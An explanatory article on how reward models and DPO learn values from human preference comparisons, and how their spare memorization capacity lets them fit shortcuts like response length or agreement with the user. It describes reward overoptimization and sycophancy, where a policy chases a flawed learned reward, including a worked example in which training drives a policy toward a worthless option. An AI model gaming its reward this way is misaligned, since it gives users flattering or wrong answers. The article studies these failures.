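# Memorization Capacity and the Learning of Human Values from Finite Feedback

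## How AI systems learn values from comparisons

Memorization capacity is the amount of information about individual training examples that a neural network can store. It matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because developers teach language models values such as honesty and helpfulness partly from a limited number of human judgments. Typically, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then use tens or hundreds of thousands of these choices to train a network with billions of adjustable numbers, which may be enough to record each choice separately. The network's output would then match the raters' choices on every case they judged but give no information about other cases. A perfect fit to the feedback is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the values behind it.

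Developers use comparisons because they have no precise formula for what people want from a response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the core problem and preference data as the proxy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

### One choice, from rater to model

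In an invented example, a student shows a language model an essay and asks whether it is ready to hand in. The model gives two responses. The first, 52 words long, points out that the central claim has no source and suggests a fix. The second, 12 words long, calls the essay perfect. A rater instructed to favor honesty picks the first. The prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻ form one preference pair.

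In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the standard account of how such pairs are used. They hired about 40 contractors and first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations on some 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine responses, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). They write that the values this captures are those of a specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

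A rater's choice is not a number, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. At a margin of 0 the probability is one half; at 2 it is 0.88; at −2 it is 0.12. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices probable, which means lowering the average of this loss over all pairs:

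loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

For the essay pair, the loss is 0.69 when the reward model gives both responses the same score, 0.13 when it scores the preferred response 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points lower. No finite margin brings the loss to zero. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change them. The data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the rewards.

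The reward model then stands in for the rater. Developers let the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, write responses to fresh prompts, and adjust it so that the responses earn more reward. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀ for the model as it was before this stage. Training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

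over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the learned reward goes on rising while true quality falls. They ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The comparisons reach the policy only through r, and any mistake in r reaches it by the same route.

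Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the starting probabilities and tilts them toward high-reward responses, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the margin. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

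DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model" because anyone who has both the trained and the starting model can compute an implicit reward from their probabilities. A response scores high if training has made it more likely. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the honest reply to the student and halving that of the flattering one produces a reward margin of 0.14 and a probability of 0.53 that the honest reply is preferred. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore removes a stage of the pipeline, but the task is still to fit a very flexible function to a finite list of choices.

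### Three functions that fit the same choices

Suppose the training set contains only the essay pair and three similar pairs. In each pair, the rater chose the honest answer, which happened to be 40 words longer. Training might produce any of these three reward functions.

- The lookup table stores the eight responses. It gives 1 to each preferred response, −1 to each rejected one and 0 to anything it has not stored.
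- The length rule gives one point for every 20 words.
- The honesty rule gives 2 points to an honest answer and 0 to a dishonest one. This is the value that the raters' instructions describe.

| Question | Words, honest answer | Words, dishonest answer | Margin: lookup table | Margin: length rule | Margin: honesty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: Is my essay ready to hand in? | 52 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
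| Training: Can I take these two medicines together? | 48 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training: Will this share double by June? | 49 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training: Did the Romans cook with tomatoes? | 50 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New: Is this mole harmless? | 47 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New: Does my business plan add up? | 9 | 49 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

On the training pairs, the three functions have the same margins, the same probabilities (0.88) and the same loss (0.13). Multiplying all the rewards by ten reduces the loss almost to zero for all three. They differ only on questions outside the training set. On the mole question, the lookup table gives each answer a probability of 0.5. On the business plan question, where the honest answer is blunt and the dishonest one is long, the length rule favors the dishonest answer with the same confidence it had on the training pairs.

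Any weighted average of the three candidates is also a candidate, since it too has a margin of 2 on every training pair. If the length rule has weight b and the honesty rule weight c, the margin is 2(b + c) for the mole and 2(c − b) for the business plan. The mixture therefore gets the mole right if either rule has any weight, but gets the business plan right only if honesty outweighs length. Adding more pairs in which honest answers are longer would not change this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. A training pair with a short honest answer would count against the pure length rule, but a network with spare capacity could keep that rule and memorize the exception.

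Real comparisons are messier than the invented ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the preferred response was the longer one in three datasets, and got 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1%. Length alone cannot fully explain the preferences in any of these datasets, since it fails on more than a third of the pairs in each. Ordinary reward models trained on the same datasets were right on 61.5%, 70% and 80% of evaluation pairs. Choosing the longer response, regardless of content, therefore achieves roughly half of the reward models' improvement over chance. A network can lower its loss further by learning real differences in quality, learning other shortcuts, or memorizing exceptions.

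All the candidate functions fit the data, so the fit cannot determine which one training produces. That depends on how much the network can store, what errors the labels contain, and which of these functions the training procedure tends to reach.

### Testing on new pairs and on new kinds of pair

The standard safeguard is to hold some pairs back from training and measure the model's accuracy on them. This works well for detecting a model that has only memorized its training pairs, as a lookup table would. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets. The held-out data revealed that the reward model overfit in a single pass when they shuffled all the comparisons into one pool. The cause was repetition, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together prevented the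 overfitting and gave much better accuracy on held-out data.

Reward models predicted the choices of raters from the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters from a group left out of training 69.6% of the time. A lookup table would have scored 50% on new comparisons from either group. The training raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve. This is good evidence that the reward models learned something general, but much weaker evidence that they learned the right thing. If the preferred answers tend to be longer in both groups, a rule that always picks the longer answer would also predict the new raters' choices better than chance.

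An in-distribution test uses new pairs from the same source as the training pairs, like the question about the mole. An out-of-distribution test uses pairs of a different kind, like the one about the business plan. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) define the shortcut problem by the gap between a reward model's results on the two tests. The probability that r(x, y⁺) exceeds r(x, y⁻) is high on pairs from the training distribution and much lower on pairs where the shortcut no longer matches the raters' choices. Their example is sycophancy. If the preferred responses in the training data mostly agree with the user, a reward model can learn to score responses by how much they agree, and it then ranks a pair wrongly when the better response disagrees.

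Testing a policy in a new setting does not always reveal which rule it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues took policies that had learned to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time on Reddit posts and 36% of the time on news. For a policy that had learned from a separate reward model, the figures were 57% and 26%. Some of that drop may only mean that the reference summaries for news were harder to beat, and the result does not show which rule either policy had learned.

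A test can distinguish the rules if it includes pairs on which they disagree. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, does this for style. It takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and includes each in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. In the Easy pairs the better response has the richer style, in the Normal pairs the styles match, and in the Hard pairs the worse response has the richer style. Each of the three ideal cases produces a different pattern of results. Two recent papers report results for reward models with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) starts from Google's Gemma 2 9B, and *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

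| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table (expected) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pure style rule (expected) | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Perfect judge of content (expected) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all domains (Wang and colleagues) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat only (Wang and colleagues) | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, all domains (Liu and colleagues) | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |

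Neither network matches any of the pure cases. Both score around 70% to 75% on Normal pairs, so they respond to content when style gives no help. But on Hard pairs both do worse than chance, and in chat the Gemma model picks the worse response seven times out of ten. In terms of the invented example, b is often larger than c. The Easy scores alone would not have revealed this. Wang and colleagues add that the surface cues do predict the preferred response in the training data, so relying on them is not an error in fitting that data.

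The shortcut can also be a bias against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise correct one or a correct one of nearly 480 words. An older model favored the wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, gave correct answers lower scores for being long, sometimes scoring them below concise wrong ones.

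DPO has the same problems because it trains on the same kind of pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined DPO on responses from pairs of models and found that length alone was a trivial shortcut for the Qwen and Gemma pairs. Length was not a trivial shortcut for the Olmo 2 pairs, but formatting such as bold type seems to have been one.

The same network can also memorize some comparisons and use shortcuts on others. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) compared how reward models treat a pair when it is in the training data and when it is not. They found that the models memorized particular pairs and relied too much on simple cues, such as length, when judging unseen pairs.

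## How much a network can store, and how little the labels contain

The lookup table in the essay example held eight responses. To memorize real preference data in the same way, a network would have to store tens of thousands of choices. Experiments on image classifiers in 2016 gave the first clear evidence that networks can easily store that much.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They trained others on the same photographs with each label chosen at random. Random labels have no relation to the photographs, so a network can fit them only by storing them. A small version of Google's Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters (the adjustable numbers), classified every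 training photograph correctly in both cases. It classified 86% of new photographs correctly after training on the true labels, but only 10%, the rate expected from guessing, after training on the random ones.

Zhang and colleagues did not change any training settings for the random labels, and fitting them took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When they randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new photographs fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. A network can thus learn the pattern in some labels and memorize the rest, and a reward model might likewise keep a length rule and memorize the exceptions.

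This was a problem for the usual theory of why learning works. Statistical learning theory limits the error on new cases by adding to the training error a term for the capacity of the class of functions H that the learner chooses from. One such term is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on n inputs:

R(H) = average over random signs s₁, …, sₙ of the maximum over h in H of (1/n) Σ sᵢ h(xᵢ)

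Each sign is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The outputs of h are also +1 or −1, but they are not random: they depend only on the function and the input. If the class contains a function that matches every possible pattern of signs, R is 1. The bound is roughly

error on new cases ≤ training error + R(H) + a term that shrinks as n grows

When R is 1, the right-hand side is at least 1, which no error rate can exceed. The random-label experiment measures R almost directly and suggests that it is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs a class can label in every possible way.

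A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. The same network with the same settings had an error of 14% after one run and 90% after the other. A bound that depends only on the network and the training procedure must cover both runs, so it cannot be lower than 90%. Uniform stability measures how much a procedure's output can change when one training example is swapped for another. Bounds based on it have the same limit, because its value does not depend on the labels.

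Regularizers, such as a penalty on large weights, did not explain the difference either. Inception classified 89% of new photographs correctly with regularizers and 86% without, and the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with them. However, AlexNet, an older design, failed to fit the random CIFAR10 labels when trained with the weight penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels to any n distinct inputs, each made up of d numbers. Their construction is a lookup table. The first d parameters project the inputs onto a line, where they land at n different points. The next n set thresholds so that each hidden unit switches on just before one of the points. Each point therefore has one more active unit than the point before it. The last n parameters are the units' output weights, and each can correct the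 output at its unit's point without changing the output at any earlier point.

### Functions that training can reach

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, therefore distinguish two kinds of capacity. Representational capacity is the set of functions that a network can express with some choice of parameters. Effective capacity belongs to a learning algorithm A, which means the network together with its training procedure, down to the learning rate and the number of passes through the data:

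EC(A) = {h : there is a dataset D such that h ∈ A(D)}

A(D) is the set of functions that A can produce from D. It can contain more than one function because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights.

Effective capacity is too large to make the bounds useful, because the networks learned the random labels by ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. EC(A) includes every function that A reaches on *some* dataset, and that dataset can be a randomly labeled copy of the photographs. A function that stores those labels therefore belongs to EC(A), even if A never produces anything like it from the true labels. Similarly, if a reward model can fit pairs with shuffled labels, its effective capacity includes lookup tables, whatever it learns from the real pairs. Arpit and colleagues conclude that notions of capacity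 that ignore the dataset are unlikely to explain generalization.

They also found that extra capacity can help. When they replaced some of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset with noise, they needed a larger network to get the best accuracy on held-out digits than they did with clean data. They hypothesized that a larger network can fit the noise without interfering with what it learns from the real digits.

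A stricter approach would keep only the functions that training produces from the kind of data in question. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that even this can fail. In their examples, which include a linear classifier and a wide neural network, gradient descent produces classifiers whose error on new cases is at most some tiny ε. They kept only those classifiers and applied uniform convergence, the technique behind most of these bounds, which requires every remaining classifier's error on a typical sample to be close to its true error. But for almost any sample, one of the remaining classifiers gets that sample wrong and nearly everything else right. The resulting bound is at least 1 − ε, although the true error is at most ε.

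The theorem covers particular settings, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work for training with explicit regularizers. Their experiments on MNIST also showed a related problem with existing bounds on test error. The bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68 as the number of training examples m grew, while the test error itself fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43.

### Measuring storage in bits

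Random labels show that a network can store a given dataset, but not how much more would fit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit. First they had to separate stored examples from general knowledge, since a model that gives the right answer to a sum may have stored it or worked it out. Let X be the dataset, M the trained model and T the true process that generates such data. Write H(X | T) for the number of bits needed to describe X to someone who already has T. Then

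unintended memorization = H(X | T) − H(X | T, M)

Memorization is the information a model holds about its particular training examples beyond what anyone could infer from the process that produced them. The rest of the model's information about those examples counts as generalization. Morris and colleagues estimate both quantities by compression, because a model that assigns probability p to a text can encode it in −log₂ p bits.

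The capacity measurement used random sequences, which allow no generalization because no sequence gives any information about another. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the units of text that language models process, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to describe, so a sequence takes 704. If a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored the difference.

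Morris et al. (2025) trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of sequences. The amount stored grew with the size of the set and then leveled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for 32-bit numbers, and they give 3.6 bits per parameter as their main figure. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 35,600 complete sequences. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss more efficient ways to store the data.

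Many reward models have far fewer trainable parameters than the language models they start from. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W + (a/r) · BA

Here a is a fixed scale and r, the rank, is a small number. If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, training adjusts only the r(d_in + d_out) entries of A and B. Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models this way from Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with 1.24 billion parameters. Their adapters had a rank of 32 and 22.5 million parameters.

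Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-sequence measurement on adapters. On a base model of 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained all the weights. At about the same size, an adapter on the layers that process each position separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one on the attention layers, which combine information across positions, stored 2.03. Once training could also adjust the overall scale of the outputs, an adapter on a randomly initialized network stored slightly more than one on a pretrained network.

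Two other measurements from 2026 are closer to the case of labels, because the network has to store one answer for each input. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France". They report that the number of facts a one-layer transformer can store grows exponentially with its width. This is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because each new entity also added a row to the model's vocabulary table, which held 99% of all parameters at the largest size. Counting every parameter, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest datasets. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only about 0.785 bits per parameter for random labels, in small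 transformers with strong regularization.

### Seven kilobytes of preferences

A preference label records a choice between two responses, so it carries at most one bit. The prompt and the responses contain far more information, but the Bradley–Terry loss only requires a reward model to score the preferred response higher, not to reproduce the text. PRISM, one of the two datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues used, contains ratings of chat models' responses by about 1,400 people from 38 countries. It has 57,900 pairs, so its labels carry at most 57,900 bits, or about seven kilobytes.

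| Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter | Storage (bits) | Storage as a multiple of PRISM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 billion (all of Llama-3.2-1B) | 3.51 | 4.4 billion | 75,000 |
| 22.5 million (the adapter on PRISM) | 2 | 45 million | 780 |
| 10 million (a smaller adapter) | 2 | 20 million | 350 |
| 10 million, at the random-label rate | 0.785 | 7.9 million | 140 |

One bit per pair is usually an overestimate, because comparisons from the same ranking overlap. In COMMUNITY, the other dataset, a user picks the best of four responses. This yields three pairs, but a choice among four options carries at most two bits, so the 137,000 pairs hold at most about 92,000 bits. A ranking of nine responses, the longest that Ouyang and colleagues collected, yields 36 pairs and at most log₂(9!) = 18.5 bits. Labels that follow a general pattern leave even less to memorize. If a rule predicts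 each label correctly with probability 0.8, then −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits per pair are left to memorize.

The count for PRISM leaves out the strength of each preference, which Verhoeven and colleagues also used in training. The four levels of strength could add two bits per pair, but the total would still be only 174,000 bits.

A more serious objection is that the capacity figures come from extremely long training. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, or about 57,000 passes through a set of 35,600 sequences. Verhoeven and colleagues made three passes through their preference data, and accuracy on held-out pairs was best after the first. Models store less when they see the data fewer times. Basareh and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit per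 parameter after 100. A short training run may therefore leave many labels unstored even though the network has ample capacity for them.

Labels need only a tiny part of a network's capacity, and a modest number of passes seems to be enough to memorize them. Verhoeven and colleagues continued five of their runs for ten passes. The loss dropped sharply after each pass, which they take as a sign that the models had memorized all the pairs. Tan and colleagues found that after 12 exposures, an adapter in ordinary supervised training had stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a random two-digit code.

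The first row of the table is also the least certain, because it applies a rate from models of at most 20 million parameters to a model about 60 times larger, whose weights already store what it learned in pretraining. The adapter rows avoid the pretraining problem because an adapter starts with nothing stored.

The calculation so far has counted only the bits needed to store the answers, but a lookup table must also tell the pairs apart. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that, up to logarithmic factors, N bits are enough for a transformer to distinguish N inputs and store their binary labels, as long as the tokens are not too similar. In their construction, an attention layer averages the tokens of each input into a number that identifies it, and later layers turn that number into the label. No network can store every possible labeling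 in fewer than N bits, because there are 2^N labelings and each requires different weights.

This shows only that such weights exist. The construction uses roughly √N parameters of √N bits each, which for PRISM would be about 240 parameters of 240 bits, while real networks use 16 or 32 bits per parameter. A cruder estimate does not depend on this construction. Suppose a network stored each pair's label with a 40-bit fingerprint of the pair, long enough that two of the 57,900 pairs would almost never share one. The fingerprints and labels would take 2.4 million bits in total, about an eighth of the smaller adapter's 20 million and less than a third of the most cautious figure in the table.

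### What networks do with spare room

In pretraining on text, by contrast, the data far exceeds what the model can store. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, around seven terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could store 3.6 gigabytes, so even compressed tenfold, the text would be almost 200 times too large. In their own experiments on text, models memorized until they were full, and their predictions on new text began to improve only after that. They suggest that a model that can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them, and that this leads to generalization.

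Preference labels don't force a network to generalize by filling its capacity, because it could store them hundreds of times over. Reward models generalize anyway. Ouyang and colleagues measured an accuracy of around 70% on the choices of new raters, which a pure lookup table could not achieve. Image classifiers also generalize despite having spare capacity. The 50,000 CIFAR10 labels amount to 166,000 bits. Even at one bit per parameter, Inception could store ten times that much, and it still classified 86% of new photographs correctly.

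Song and Ye examined how a network's size affects what it learns. They trained small transformers to do division modulo a prime number p, using half of all possible questions for training and half for testing. A network can fit the training half by storing the answers or by learning the arithmetic. For p = 127, there are 8,001 training questions, whose answers would take about 56,000 bits to store, close to the total for PRISM's labels. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network with about 71,000 parameters could store them.

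Even networks with capacity well above the size of the dataset learned the arithmetic without delay. Only much larger ones memorized the training answers first and generalized later, a pattern researchers call grokking.

Song and Ye explain the change as a race between memorizing and generalizing. For each network size, they measured how many passes the network needed to fit random labels with the same information content, and how many it needed to answer 99% of unseen division questions correctly. Both times fell as networks grew, but the time to memorize fell more steeply at first. Grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal, typically at a size about a third smaller. The time to memorize depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would fill, and was roughly 12 · e^(11f) passes. It was about 3,000 passes for labels that filled half the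 capacity and 15 for labels that filled 2%.

PRISM's labels would fill 0.3% of the smaller adapter's capacity. If reward models behaved like Song and Ye's networks, they would be in the range where memorization is fastest. They may well behave differently, because Song and Ye trained tiny networks from scratch on arithmetic, and a pretrained model may already have features that make a general rule quick to learn. The experiments still show that a network with room to memorize the answers does not always memorize them first.

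The memorization capacity of a reward model is therefore "unlimited" only in the sense that the labels do not fill it. A large enough collection of text would exceed it, but PRISM's labels take up less than 1% of it even on the most cautious figure above. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter would have to be cut to fewer than 29,000 parameters before PRISM's labels no longer fit. Even then, the limit would exclude only the lookup table. The length rule would still fit, because counting words takes very little storage, probably less than judging honesty. At ordinary sizes, a network has room for all three functions and any mixture of them, so capacity cannot explain which one it learns.

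## Why fitting every comparison distorts the reward

When a network can fit every label, training can keep widening the margins long after the network ranks every pair correctly. On a pair with reward margin m, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(m), and its slope is −σ(−m), which is −0.5 at a margin of 0, −0.12 at 2 and −0.007 at 5. The slope never reaches zero, so each training step widens the margin a little more. If nothing else constrains the two rewards, the margin grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

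The rater's preference may have been slight. Suppose raters would pick the first of two responses 55% of the time. The margin that matches this is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If a hundred raters judged the pair, about 45 would pick the other response, which would keep the fitted margin near 0.20. In general, when a share p of the comparisons favors the first response, the best-fitting margin is log(p/(1 − p)). With only one label per pair, as is typical in preference datasets, p is either 1 or 0 and the best-fitting margin is infinite. The loss is the same whether that label reflects one rater's slight preference or a choice all raters would make.

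In a network, different pairs share parameters, which can limit the margins. A reward model that could only count words would learn a finite weight for length, because the longer response loses about 40% of real comparisons. But if the network also memorizes those exceptions, nothing limits the weight. Once it ranks all the training pairs correctly, doubling every reward lowers the loss on every pair.

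Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, observed this growth in practice. A reward model usually computes its score by multiplying a hidden state, the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, by a vector of weights. In their models, the length of the weight vector stayed close to 1 throughout training, but the distance between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses kept growing, much more for some pairs than for others.

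### One comparison against a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses a three-option example to show how much a single comparison can distort the reward. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 each have a true reward of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 1 beats either other option with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once.

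Option 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons, so the estimated margin is log(731/269), almost exactly the true value of 1. The single comparison has two possible results:

- With probability 0.73, option 1 wins, and the best fit puts it infinitely far above option 3. The order is right, but the true margin is 1.
- With probability 0.27, option 3 wins, and the best fit puts it infinitely far above option 1. A worthless option now has the highest reward.

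The frequent comparisons do little harm because they contradict one another, and the 269 losses keep the margin finite, but nothing contradicts the rare comparison. More comparisons of options 1 and 3 would solve the problem, and Zhu and colleagues note that the estimates converge to the true rewards when every pair keeps a fixed share of a growing dataset. They also prove that the problem can persist at any dataset size above 500 if the rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If each of n comparisons has a 1/n chance of being between options 1 and 3, the probability of exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36. Option 3 then wins it more than 26% of the time, so the worthless option ranks first with a probability of at least 0.09. Language data resembles this case because new prompts bring new responses that raters have compared only once or twice.

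The risk increases with the number of rare options. If ten worthless options are each compared once with option 1, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%.

Training a policy to maximize these rewards pushes it toward option 3, whose high reward is an error. Suppose reward training stops when option 3 is only 5 points above option 1, and the policy starts with equal probabilities and a penalty of β = 1. The optimal policy then picks option 3 more than 99% of the time, and its average true reward falls from 0.33 to less than 0.01. If the margin were infinite, no finite penalty would keep the optimal policy from always picking option 3.

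### The one-epoch rule and its exceptions

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for a single epoch, or one pass through the training data, because further epochs quickly overfit it and clearly worsened the loss on held-out data. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by up to 50% made little difference. Training reward models for one epoch became standard practice.

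Later results are milder. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 reward models and tested them mainly on picking the one good response out of four, where guessing would score 25%. These are the average scores from their comparison of training lengths:

| Starting model and preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
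| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest. Some of the gains may be due to chance, since two runs with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. But of the eighteen best models, one for each combination of starting model and data, eight had trained for two epochs. Some developers now routinely use two epochs. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) does so at a learning rate of 0.000002.

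The table suggests that the total distance training moves the network matters more than the number of epochs. Three epochs at the lowest learning rate gave the same score as one epoch at three times that rate. Ouyang and colleagues used a rate of 0.000009, which falls between the rates where a second epoch helped and the one where it hurt, but the models and batch sizes differ too much for a direct comparison.

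The studies also measured different things. Ouyang and colleagues were describing held-out loss, while the RewardBench 2 scores are mostly accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, but the loss also depends on the size of the margin. For new comparisons between options 1 and 3, where option 1 should win 73% of the time, the two measures come out as follows:

| Learned margin of option 1 over option 3 | Expected held-out loss | Expected held-out accuracy |
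|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 (the true margin) | 0.58 | 73% |
| 5 | 1.35 | 73% |
| 10 | 2.69 | 73% |
| −5 | 3.66 | 27% |

At a margin of 5, the model has the best possible accuracy but nearly twice the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to both responses. If extra epochs mostly widen margins that already have the right sign, the loss will rise while accuracy stays the same.

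That explains only some of the evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that extra epochs barely reduced accuracy on a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, but accuracy dropped on another dataset, of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. At the highest learning rate in RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by almost six points between the first epoch and the third. When Ouyang and colleagues grouped the pairs by prompt to prevent overfitting, both accuracy and held-out loss improved. Both outcomes can occur in the three-option example, where the single comparison only inflates a margin if option 1 wins but reverses the order if option 3 wins.

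A rise in loss can do harm even when accuracy holds up, because the policy trains on the rewards themselves. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty β, so developers can correct for it by raising β, but this does not correct for margins that have grown unevenly. When Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary training with their own method on the Reddit summaries, small differences in loss and accuracy led to a significant difference in policy quality. Malik and colleagues saw much less effect. Their reward models trained for one and three epochs at the highest learning rate produced policies that scored 60.7 and 60.2 on a set of nine tasks, up from 54.1 before this training. However, they reported the best checkpoint from each policy's training, which would hide any decline later in the run.

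### When repetition helps despite a rising loss

A result from a different kind of training gives a stronger reason not to rely on held-out loss. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate long written solutions to problems. They fixed the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied how many different solutions the model saw. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions after one pass through 51,200 solutions, and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600. After the 32 passes, it had memorized the training solutions, in the sense that its top prediction for every token was correct, and its loss on held-out solutions had risen substantially.

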